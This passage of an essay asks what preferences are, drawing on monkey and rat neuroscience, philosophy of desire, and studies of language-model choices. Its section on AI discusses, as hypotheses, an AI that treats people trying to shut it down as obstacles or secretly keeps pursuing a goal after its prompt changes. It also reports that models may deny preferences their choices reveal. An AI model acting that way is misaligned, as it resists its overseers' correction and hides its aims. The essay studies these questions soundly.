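So the current should favour whichever juice has the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues ran 97 sessions of about 500 trials each, applying a current of 50 microamps on roughly half the trials. Choices tended to shift as predicted. Across sessions, the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34, so the difference in ranges accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the shifts. This effect is modest, but in 33 pairs of sessions with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the ranges still tended to move the shift in the predicted direction.

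In another experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, in sessions of about 400 trials. Strong current during one offer made them more likely to choose the other, presumably because it interfered with working out what that offer was worth. Strong current during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made their choices less consistent. However, a current that strong might have affected nearby regions too.

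Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore tried much weaker currents. Applying these during the second offer also made choices less consistent, but it didn't systematically change how much the monkeys valued one juice relative to the other.

| Current (microamps) | Timing | Sessions | Main effect |
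|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | First offer | 49 | No increase in inconsistency |
| 5–15 | Second offer | 42 | Less consistent choices |
| 50 | Both offers together | 97 | Shift towards the juice with the wider range |
| 100 or more | First offer | 29 | Shift towards the second offer |
| 100 or more | Second offer | 25 | Shift towards the first offer, less consistent choices |

The weak current didn't change the monkeys' response times or make them abandon more trials, so they probably hadn't just lost interest. Oddly, inconsistency increased at 5 to 15 microamps and again at about 125, but not at 25 or 50. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that weak currents mainly activate cells that inhibit other cells, which upsets the balance that the comparison depends on.

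These experiments fit mentalism, since a change inside the monkey altered its choices while the juices stayed the same. But they don't quite show that the current changed what the monkey wanted. Its preferences could have stayed the same while the current made it overestimate the amount of juice in an offer, which would affect its choices in much the same way. The problem of separating beliefs from desires therefore also arises in experiments on the brain.

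### Does the brain add up the value of each option?

The usual interpretation of these results is that the brain works out a total value for each option and then compares the totals. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, dispute this. They offered two monkeys drinks that differed in sweetness and in how likely the monkey was to receive them. A separate coloured bar represented each feature, and its colour determined whether a taller or a shorter bar was better.

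When one drink was both sweeter and more likely, the choice should have been easy. But the monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars used opposite codes and so did the two probability bars. Using different codes for the sweetness and probability of the *same* drink made no difference. This suggests that the monkeys at least sometimes compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

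Perkins and Rich also recorded from 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. At any moment, only about 10 per cent responded to both features of the chosen drink as they would if they encoded its total value, while 20 to 30 per cent responded to just one feature. Neurons responded to the feature the monkey was looking at, and less strongly if the other drink rated highly on that feature. Hayden (2025) says in *Compare first, evaluate later* that this challenges the standard view that the brain evaluates options before comparing them.

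The two methods can still produce the same ranking. Suppose a drink has sweetness s and probability p, with weights v and w for how much each matters. Then, for drinks A and B:

v(s_A − s_B) + w(p_A − p_B) = (v s_A + w p_A) − (v s_B + w p_B)

The left side of the equation describes a monkey that compares the drinks one feature at a time and adds up the differences, while the right side describes one that works out a total for each drink and compares the totals. The monkeys' choices fit a weighted sum better than a product, so we can't tell from their choices alone which side describes their brains. If the definition by effects is right, the two methods also produce the same preference. But if the left side describes the brain, a monkey could prefer A to B without representing how good either drink is overall. That would fit the observation that people often know which of two things they want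 more without knowing how much they want either.

Perkins and Rich's result doesn't refute the stimulation experiments. Perkins and Rich recorded from neurons but didn't alter their activity, and showing each feature as a separate bar may have encouraged the monkeys to compare features. Ballesta and colleagues instead showed each offer as one set of squares, with colour showing the juice and the number showing the amount. It would be interesting to repeat the stimulation experiments with Perkins and Rich's task.

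Experiments on rodents raise a different doubt, about whether an animal needs the orbitofrontal cortex to choose. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reports that switching off the middle part of this region didn't change rats' choices. An earlier experiment on the outer part had the same result. The method did work, because it disrupted the rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on the region.

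Mice behaved differently in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020). According to Ballesta and colleagues' summary, switching off the region made the mice less consistent, because they fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other parts of the brain also represent value, and that interfering with them affects decisions too. Preferences may depend on a network in which some parts can compensate for others. Differences between the species or tasks studied may also explain why the results differ.

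### Wanting without liking

Choice experiments rarely distinguish between an animal that wants a juice and one that enjoys it. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that wanting and enjoying involve different brain processes.

Berridge used facial reactions to measure enjoyment. Rats stick their tongues out in a characteristic way when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies do much the same. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by tube, but they still reacted to sugar as if they liked it. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment.

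In another experiment, rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever was followed by a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they came to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, although the salty water had always disgusted them. They couldn't have been repeating an action that had been rewarded before. Their brains apparently combined what they knew about the lever with their new need for salt.

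Berridge concludes that dopamine mainly drives wanting. A small dose of an opioid in certain tiny areas of the brain can increase liking. Wanting and liking usually go together, but in addiction someone can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

This is a problem for the older economic view that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure. But it doesn't follow that preferences are what Berridge calls wanting. He usually puts the word in quotation marks because he means a pull towards something, often triggered in a person or animal by a reminder of it. A smoker who smells tobacco may feel this pull and still have a considered goal of quitting. Berridge treats such goals as a separate, more cognitive form of wanting.

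### Can reward learning explain what a desire is?

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gives dopamine a different role. His theory of desire draws on experiments from the 1990s in which Wolfram Schultz and others recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dropped below its normal level.

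The neurons seem to signal how much better or worse things are than expected:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose Nora tries a new café and expects a reward of 0.4, but the tea is worth 1. The error is 0.6. If her brain corrects its expectation by half the error, she will expect 0.7 next time, then 0.85, and so on. The same error signal strengthens her tendency to repeat whatever she did just before it, so she becomes more likely to return.

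On Schroeder's theory, Nora desires something intrinsically (for its own sake) if her brain treats it as a reward, meaning that representing it as true helps to produce a learning signal. If she intrinsically desires her sister's safety, news that her sister is safe will tend to increase the signal. Desires usually cause pleasure and action, but the desire itself is the link between the representation and the signal. The theory could naturally be extended to say that Nora prefers tea to coffee if tea contributes more to the signal.

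Schroeder's theory correctly implies that the woman with a stutter doesn't desire to stutter, because her brain doesn't treat stuttering as a reward. It also offers an answer to Armstrong's puzzle about minus signs. If one outcome strengthens the actions that led to it and another weakens the actions that led to it, we have a reason to call the first one the preferred end of Nora's scale, though this choice is still a convention, like the definition of "hotter".

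Berridge's experiments make the theory less secure. The rats wanted the salty water before they could have learned that it was good, and mice that can't make dopamine can still learn where food is, although they need drugs to move enough to show it. Schroeder could answer that he is identifying desire with whatever system carries out reward learning, and that neuroscientists may yet revise their account of dopamine.

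A harder objection is that learning seems to be the wrong basis for a definition of desire. Imagine an illness that stops Nora's brain from learning through reward but leaves the rest of her intact. She still orders tea, sends back coffee and looks forward to her next cup. It would be strange to say that she no longer wants tea. In a real brain, damage to the dopamine system also makes it hard to start moving, so this exact case may never occur. But the example suggests that reward learning explains how people acquire many of their desires better than it explains what a desire is.

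### Why would an animal need to rank its options?

The worms suggest that an animal can choose consistently without storing values, so it isn't obvious why any animal evolved preferences as real inner states. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that it is easier to explain why animals evolved beliefs. Predators and prey hide and mislead, so an animal benefits from combining several sources of information about them. Its own body gains nothing by misleading it about hunger or thirst, so a simple drive to eat when hungry and drink when thirsty might be enough.

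David Spurrett replies that the difficulty is in deciding what to do, not in detecting needs. An animal with a flexible body can do many things, and the advantages and disadvantages of each change with its surroundings and its own condition. A thirsty antelope may do better to wait if there is a lion by the river, unless it is about to collapse from thirst. Spurrett argues that such animals benefit from inner states that represent the expected value of the actions open to them, and he takes preferences to be states of this kind.

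One advantage of valuing actions on a single scale is that an animal has less to keep track of. An animal with 20 possible actions has 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to choose between. If it had a separate rule for each pair, the rules would have to change whenever it got hungrier or a lion moved. With a single scale, it needs only 20 values to rank all 190 pairs. A worm clamped between two streams has so few options that a rule about bending its head may be all it needs.

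Spurrett's argument plausibly explains why preferences would be useful, but evolution doesn't always produce the most efficient solution. Perkins and Rich's monkeys may have chosen between drinks without giving each one a total value, and preference reversals suggest that people don't always use one fixed scale. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that selection would favour some way of ranking actions than to the claim that brains value everything on a single scale.

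### From juice to careers

In *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, a WashU news article about the stimulation experiments, Padoa-Schioppa says that the same circuit probably underlies human choices between restaurant dishes, election candidates, careers and marriage partners. Some evidence supports a connection, since people whose orbitofrontal cortex degenerates often make abnormal decisions, and activity there tracks how much people value their options.

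Choosing between juices is still very different from choosing a spouse or a career. The monkeys made hundreds of similar choices in a session and tasted the result within seconds, whereas someone may choose a career only once or twice in her life, and may have to work out what she cares about as she goes along. Nearly all the earlier experiments also offered only two options at a time. *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk* (Barretto-Garcia, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa, 2026) addresses this limit by recording from monkeys choosing among three.

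Offer value cells adjust to the range of values available, so the same firing rate can represent a small value in one session and a much larger one in another. If similar cells in Nora's brain fired as fast for a good cup of tea as for good news about her sister, we couldn't conclude that she cares about them equally. We would need to observe her comparing the two, or to work out how the cells had adjusted.

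Knowing the mechanism might not settle what the smoker who wishes she didn't smoke prefers, either. Suppose we learned that the smell of tobacco triggers a powerful burst of dopamine in her brain, that she barely enjoys cigarettes any more, and that she has a stable plan to quit. These facts would explain why she keeps smoking and why she regrets it. But a friend who wanted to give her what she prefers would still have to decide whether to hand her a cigarette or hide the packet.

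## Do language models have preferences on this definition?

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue any text it is given. Researchers can give it the same choice a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to see what affects its answer, which nobody can do with the smoker's morning. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models make tens of thousands of choices, at a cost of about 800 dollars. People were already arguing about how to apply the definition by effects to language models before anyone had made many such measurements.

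### The blender that fetches apples

Soares, who wrote about the stamp-collecting robot, proposed a version of the definition for AI systems in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI, so this isn't behaviourism about preferences.

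His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, even if we knew nothing about its insides.

Language models didn't seem to want much in 2023, and some people took this as evidence against the prediction that AI systems would pursue goals. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long projects, such as new engineering work, and that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects involve surprises, and a person won't finish one if she switches to a different goal after each surprise. An AI that can finish such projects must keep returning to some target, so from the outside it will look as if it wants something. The target need not be the one its developers intended,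 just as people who want sex may not want babies.

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since then, so it matters more now whether he was right.

### Changing the prompt

One commenter objected that language models already met this definition. If someone asks a model how to achieve a goal and mentions some obstacles, it suggests ways around them, and with the right tools it can often carry out its suggestions. But if she then asks for help with a different goal, it will pursue that one just as readily, so she can control what it "wants" by changing the instructions in its prompt. Soares's post ends with an AI that treats people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. The commenter thought that arguments about such an AI depend on wants that people can't control, and that Soares had shifted from one meaning of "want" to another.

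Another reader replied that a want is still a want if people can control it, and that control is a separate question. That seems right, and we can use the definition by effects to investigate control by treating a new prompt as another disturbance. If someone turns the heater's dial from 20 to 15, the heater lets the room cool to 15 and doesn't turn the dial back. A model that drops a goal as soon as the prompt changes is similar. If it secretly kept pursuing the old goal, or changed the prompt back, the goal would be its own in a much stronger sense.

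Soares makes a good case that an AI must keep a target long enough to finish a project, but this doesn't show that the AI will defend the target against people who want to change it. He could answer that an AI has a reason to resist being shut down, because it couldn't then finish the project. But a later reviewer of the post points out that an AI could also want to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two aims conflict. Another reader compared many human goals to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to keep itself going for its own sake. Researchers therefore need to test whether a particular AI protects its goals.

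### Where does the system end?

We also have to decide which system we are judging. One commenter considered the language model alone, which takes in text and produces text, and need not aim at any result in the outside world. If we also include the prompt, some tools, and a program that keeps calling the model for the next step, the whole system may pursue a goal despite all sorts of obstacles.

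Soares had argued elsewhere that using the model only as an adviser wouldn't avoid the issue in long projects, because nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. A biologist's next experiment depends on the result of the last one, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly long, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. A commenter replied that the biologist can ask the model again after each experiment. She can, but then she is the one who keeps returning to the goal. If a program does the asking, the model and the program together keep returning to it.

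The definition can consistently give different answers for the two boxes, just as the hiring committee had a circular preference although none of its members did. To find out which part is responsible for a preference, we can change one part at a time. Suppose an automated travel assistant always books the cheapest train. If it still does so after its developer swaps in a different model, the preference probably comes from the prompt. If the developer instead keeps the model but removes every mention of price from the prompt, and the assistant still books the cheapest train, the preference probably comes from the model.

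### Parrots, kayaks and the letter A

To find preferences that come from the model, researchers mostly use prompts that leave the choice open. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other.

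They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. If outcome x has mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Suppose a parrot has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The number in brackets is then 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If the fitted means and variances predict the model's answers well, those answers nearly follow one ranking.

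The fit improved as models got larger and scored better on a test of general knowledge. Larger models were also more decisive, and their answers were less often circular. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns are circular. The largest models gave circular answers for less than 1 per cent of groups.

The rankings extended beyond choices between two options. Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

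The method can also reveal rankings that a model might not report. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same height, and used these to calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. They say the same model may deny preferring one country's people over another's when asked directly.

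Larger models also tended to give lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This bears on whether models protect their goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

All this is good evidence that larger models give consistent answers. But if we define preferences by their effects, we need to know what those answers cause, and choosing "A" only puts a letter on a screen without giving anyone a parrot. If a model wanted these outcomes, we might expect it to work harder when someone offered them as a reward. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. Perhaps the models don't want the outcomes, or don't treat such offers as real.

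Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these formulas did nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the answers. This shows that the activity contains information about the ranking, but not that the model uses that information to choose. Similarly, recordings from a monkey's neurons didn't show that the neurons affected its choice of juice until researchers stimulated them.

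### Doing the chosen task

Several studies compare what models say in general with what they do in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats the principles a model states in reply to general questions as its stated preferences, and its decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences. For example, a model might answer whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide what to do when told that it controls a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is also imaginary, so the comparison is between two kinds of statement. They cite other work that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions, and a study in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved differently.

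In the paper's own experiments, each model had to do the task it picked. One experiment offered a short version of a job and a long version exactly twice the size. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures to Celsius, and others were creative, such as inventing a funny meaning for "NASA". When tedious and creative jobs needed answers of the same length, models usually chose the short version more often for the tedious ones, so they weren't just avoiding long answers. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

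In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but 20 were artificial. To make these, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked and then worked backwards to questions that would produce similar writing. Nearly every model liked these artificial questions best. Wang and colleagues scored the questions on the scale used for chess ratings:

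P(chooses the first option) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(d + α) ÷ 400))

Here d is how many points higher the first option scores, and α is the model's bias towards that option. With no bias, an option that leads by 600 points has a 97 per cent chance of being chosen, and the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was typically larger than this. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so an unbiased model would choose them over those only about 14 per cent of the time. These results rely on each model's own labels for the questions, and the models agreed only moderately on the labels. The models may also have been responding to some other feature that such questions tend to share.

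These choices have effects because they determine which task the model does. Under the definition by effects, a model that reliably picks metaphors over temperature conversions has at least a narrow preference for metaphors. The experiments provide less evidence about persistence. A next step would be to give the model the task it turned down, as the waiter brings Nora coffee, and see whether the model does anything about it. In another experiment, with professional tasks, Wang and colleagues cut off every answer after 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), so nobody saw whether the models would have stuck with their choices.

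It is also unclear whether the preferences would survive a change of character. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's behaviour largely follows whichever persona it is imitating. If a model chose the alphabetical sorting when prompted to act as an enthusiastic filing clerk, its dislike of tedium would belong more to its usual persona than to the model itself. The available tools also affect what models choose to do. When Wang and colleagues let the models write freely, 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative. With a web browser and other tools, the models differed much more from one another. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures.

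Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these preferences are unintended by-products of training, since companies have good reason to want models that will do tedious work. They couldn't test this because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

### Which option comes first?

Several models in these experiments strongly tended to choose an option because of its position. A bias of 200 points means that a model facing two equally good options picks the one in its favoured position 76 per cent of the time. Swapping the order and averaging removes the bias from the ranking, but it can also hide the bias, because a model that always answered "A" would score 50 per cent on every pair, the same as a model with no preference.

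This affects the finding that more capable models are more consistent. Across all 20 models, more capable ones made fewer circular choices about which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the models whose bias was 200 points or more, it was −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models left. Wang and colleagues think the full results are more representative, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Their reasoning holds if we only want to know whether a single ranking fits the choices. But a model could become more consistent just by losing a habit of picking "A", without coming to care more about the options.

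The preferences a model appears to have also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could give a neutral answer to general questions about their values, their answers better predicted what they chose when forced to decide in particular cases. This would make sense if models often answer the general questions at random when forced to choose. But when models could also stay neutral in the particular cases, many of them consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between the rankings from the two kinds of question fell to around zero or below. Some apparent preferences may therefore exist only when a model cannot decline to choose. Similarly, Nora might pick a drink at random if she had to order one.

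### A developer's assessment of its own model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes preferences in its published assessments because it thinks they may matter to a model's welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had models choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. A task's apparent helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the models' choices. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. Mythos Preview was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom to explore.

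Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so we would expect them to choose helpful and harmless tasks. Under the definition by effects, learning a preference doesn't make it any less real, since Nora presumably learned to like tea too. The models' preference for difficult tasks is more interesting, partly because it fits what Wang and colleagues found about tedium in other companies' models. But Wang and colleagues also note that Anthropic's reports cover only Claude models and five features of tasks.

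In another part of the summary, *Model Welfare*, Anthropic writes that it remains deeply uncertain but is slightly more confident in its evidence for this model. The model's answers were less formulaic and harder to change by nudging. Resistance to nudging is the most relevant of these findings to the definition by effects, because a nudge is a small disturbance.

None of this shows what causes the choices. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies how AI models treat one another. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another AI agent that expressed distress. It showed more regard for other models when it had to give up less to help them and when they expressed more distress. But Cassel and colleagues say they can't easily tell whether concern for the other agent caused this behaviour. A model that had only learned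 to write like a considerate colleague might behave the same way.

Anthropic also found that representations of emotion concepts in Mythos Preview's internal activity correlated with the preferences the model expressed. This is some evidence that the stated preferences are more than stock phrases. However, a model presumably needs some representation of fear to write about a frightened character, so finding that representation active while it works on a task doesn't show that it feels afraid.

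## Does a preference need a feeling or a reason, and which ones matter morally?

A language model could pass every behavioural test for a preference and feel nothing. Some people would say that such a model doesn't prefer anything, and others that its preferences don't matter morally. These reactions are hard to assess because language models are so unfamiliar. Philosophers have argued about a simpler case, an imaginary man with one very strange habit.

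### The man who turns on radios

In 1993, Warren Quinn described a man with a disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought the disposition might explain what the man does, but that it "does not make the act sensible".

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, defend Quinn's verdict and fill in some details. The radio man acts intentionally. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that they will explode. The question is whether he has any reason to turn them on, however weak, given what he knows. (A reason in this sense doesn't guarantee a good result. If someone wants gin and has good grounds to think there is gin in her glass, she has a reason to drink it, even if the glass actually contains petrol.)

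If preferences are defined by their effects, the radio man seems to prefer radios to be on. He would presumably turn a radio back on if someone turned it off, and he might look for the key if he found the door locked. But if a preference must give its holder some reason to act, and he has none, the definition is too broad.

Quinn thought that a person needs to see something good in where she is heading, or something bad in what she is leaving behind. Smithies and Weiss disagree, because a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of good. They argue from reflection instead:

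1. Someone has a reason to do something only if she could rationally conclude, just by reflecting, that she has one.
2. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing that appeals to him about turning on radios, and no benefit to anyone.
3. He could discover his disposition by watching what he does, but the mere fact that he tends to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it.
4. So he has no reason to turn on radios.

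The suggestion that he would have to watch himself is doubtful, because a man who stays away from exploding radios is making plans, and people usually know their plans without observing their own behaviour. But he could know his plan without knowing what was worthwhile about it, so the argument still holds.

### What is he missing?

Michael Smith answers that the radio man lacks a disposition. People who are disposed to make the world a certain way are usually also disposed to like it when it is that way, but the radio man would get no pleasure from a house full of working radios. If Smith is right, a naturalist can complete the account by adding the disposition to like the result.

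Smithies and Weiss object that liking a result is different from feeling drawn to it. Someone can long for retirement and then find it dull, or dread a party and then enjoy it. They think the radio man lacks any tendency to feel attracted to turning on radios. Such a tendency is also a disposition, though one to feel something, so they disagree with Smith mainly about which feeling matters.

Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, think that Quinn's description of a man who turns on radios leaves out too much to tell whether he wants them on. If his arm just shoots out and turns the knob whenever he passes a radio, that is no more a desire than a tendency to blink. If he also thinks about radios, plans how to reach them, and objects when people get in his way, he does seem to want them on, much as a baby can want its mother to cuddle it before it has any idea of what is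 good. He might deny wanting this, but he might mean only that he disowns the desire, as an ex-smoker might when she says she has no desire for a cigarette despite craving one.

Copp and Sobel also consider Scanlon's view that desiring something involves seeing a reason for it. The radio man might keep thinking how nice it would be if every radio were on, but this could just be a second symptom of an obsession, and he might sincerely deny that he wants them on. They suggest that a radio man whose behavior is like blinking lacks a thick enough set of dispositions, rather than an evaluation.

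That is a good reply to the version with the jerking arm. But the man Smithies and Weiss describe already has some of the usual links to other attitudes, since he takes account of his beliefs and his wish to stay alive. If we give him the rest of the links but no feelings, it isn't absurd to say that he prefers the radios on. It still seems odd that this preference gives him no reason. Quinn was sure that the man had no reason, but unsure whether the disposition was a desire.

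Smithies and Weiss argue that giving reasons is part of what we ordinarily mean by "desire". They focus on basic desires, which people don't hold for any further reason. All basic desires, they say, give reasons without needing support from other reasons, and only feelings of attraction or aversion, or dispositions to have them, can do this. They conclude that all basic desires are such feelings or dispositions.

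A defender of the definition by effects can reject the first step, that every desire gives a reason. Davidson gave the example of a man with a sudden yen to drink a can of paint. The man seems to have no reason to drink it. Smithies and Weiss reply that he has a weak reason, which the prospect of being sick outweighs. Anyone who finds this hard to believe already accepts that some desires don't give reasons, and the radio man's desire could be one of them.

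### Reasons that science doesn't describe

Some philosophers think no science could describe facts about reasons. David Enoch defended a view like this in 2011. He held that there are facts about what we have reason to do in addition to all the natural facts, and that alien scientists who left out these facts about reasons would be missing part of reality. Derek Parfit also thought such truths are irreducible, but he denied that they add anything to what exists.

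This is non-naturalism about reasons, which doesn't imply non-naturalism about preferences. Enoch's facts would determine whether Nora has a reason to help her sister, or whether she ought to care more about her sister than about tea, but not which she actually cares about more. Similarly, a belief in ghosts is an ordinary psychological state whether or not ghosts exist.

One critic of this kind of non-naturalism imagines a robot programmed to follow a ranking of possible worlds, which is supposedly in an envelope buried in Mount Everest. The robot guesses the ranking and acts on its guesses. It also digs for the envelope, and it could keep digging even if the envelope didn't exist. We can describe everything that makes it dig without mentioning anything non-physical.

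The same critic imagines learning for certain that there are no non-natural facts about reasons, then finding a deer caught in barbed wire. The critic would still want to free it. Enoch could answer that nothing would then make freeing the deer the right choice, but he would have no grounds to deny that the critic preferred to free it.

The two issues reconnect if attitudes are partly made up of the norms that apply to them. Copp and Sobel point out that Scanlon can sound as if he holds this view. On this reading, part of what makes something an intention is that it *ought* to respond to judgements about reasons. Since Scanlon doesn't think that facts about reasons are natural, intentions and desires would be partly non-natural too, and everyday psychology wouldn't be an empirical subject. Copp and Sobel find this so radical that they doubt Scanlon meant it. On the reading they prefer, which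 a naturalist about preferences can accept, an intention is a complicated set of dispositions, and the norms apply to it because of what it is.

Smithies and Weiss's argument about the word "desire" raises a similar worry. If a state must give reasons in order to count as a desire, and giving reasons is non-natural, then having a desire is non-natural too. But they could use reasons only to identify the state, as a doctor might identify a drug as "whatever cures this infection" and then describe it entirely by its chemistry. On their theory, the state that gives reasons is a disposition to feel something, so the next question is whether a naturalist can account for feelings.

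### Felt and inferred preferences

The proposer in the 2013 debate distinguished inferred preferences from felt ones. An inferred preference is one that an observer would attribute to someone from her behaviour, by treating her as rational. For human beings, inferred preferences get very complicated, and they may have to change from moment to moment to stay consistent. A felt preference is something a person experiences a desire for, whether or not it affects what she does. The proposer also allowed for things the person would experience a desire for if she understood herself better.

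In discussing the two machines that paint everything blue, the proposer said that their behaviour gives no direct evidence that either machine feels anything. The machine that presses the button has to take account of what people see, so we might suspect that it has feelings. But that assumes that systems with sophisticated goals resemble us in other ways, and the proposer expected this assumption to fail in important cases.

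The proposer argued that only the inferred preferences matter if we want to know what a machine will do to its surroundings. The definition by effects leaves out feelings, which is a weak objection when the definition is used for that purpose but a stronger one when it is offered as a complete account of human preferences. The radio man has an inferred preference without a felt one. Strawson's weather watchers, who hope for sunshine but can't act, would have felt preferences that nobody could infer from their behaviour.

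### How far does the hard problem reach?

The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "the hard problem of consciousness" for the question of why any physical process comes with experience. He thinks we could know everything about how Nora's brain directs her towards tea and still not know why wanting it feels like anything.

A felt preference also has a functional role. When Nora feels drawn to tea, the feeling tends to hold her attention, affect her plans and lead her to say that she would like some. These effects are hard to explain, but in the way that scientific questions usually are. Smithies and Weiss accept that an "affective zombie", a creature with no feelings of attraction or aversion, could have states that move it to act exactly as ours move us. If that is possible, we can explain why Nora orders tea without solving the hard problem of consciousness.

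Smithies and Weiss argue that a feeling's role in motivating action can't be what makes it positive or negative. They build on David Lewis's example of a madman who feels pain as we do but has no motivation to prevent it or get rid of it. They extend the case to someone who avoids pleasure, though it attracts him, and pursues pain, though it repels him, and they think we can coherently imagine this person.

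But it matters how much else we change. Suppose the man runs towards pain but dreads it beforehand, screams while it lasts and begs people to stop him. We can easily believe that the pain feels bad, and that something has gone wrong between his feelings and his muscles. Now suppose he also looks forward to the pain, savours it, remembers it fondly and recommends it to friends. It is much less clear that we are still imagining a bad feeling. The example shows that pain can feel bad to someone who runs towards it, but perhaps not that it can feel bad without any of its usual effects.

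People with pain asymbolia report pain but don't find it unpleasant or wish it would stop. This suggests that the unpleasantness and the wish are closely linked, but it doesn't show whether the wish makes the pain unpleasant or the other way round.

The hard problem of consciousness arises as much for seeing red as for preferences. Someone who thinks that experience is non-physical can still accept a naturalistic account of the preferences we infer from Nora's behaviour, but not of felt preferences, which include an experience by definition. So a naturalist who wants to explain *all* human preferences needs a view about consciousness.

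Nora can still prefer tea when she isn't thinking about it. Even Smithies and Weiss, whose theory gives feelings the central role, treat basic desires mainly as dispositions to feel. Someone who hates tomatoes can avoid them at a salad bar while absorbed in a conversation, because she *would* feel disgusted if she thought about eating one.

### Preferences in a world of cells

It might not matter much whether the radio man has a preference if nobody had to act on it. But preference utilitarians think we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, adding up the results for everyone, so they need to know whose preferences to include.

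Economic versions of this theory usually start from a list of people and their utility functions. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018 version; first published in 2015), Oesterheld uses a six-step method to try to do without the list. He works with cellular automata, toy universes made of cells that change according to fixed rules. The rules don't specify which cells make up a person.

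1. *Describe the world.* Each cell has one of a few possible values, such as on or off. A rule takes the whole world from one moment to the next, and a history, h, records every moment.
2. *Consider every possible owner of a preference.* Any finite set of cells, with the values they have at one moment, is a "structure", s. Most structures are meaningless patches, but a few might be animals.
3. *Treat goals as hypotheses.* A utility function, u, gives a number to each complete history. Before looking at the structure, give every utility function a probability, with simpler ones getting more.
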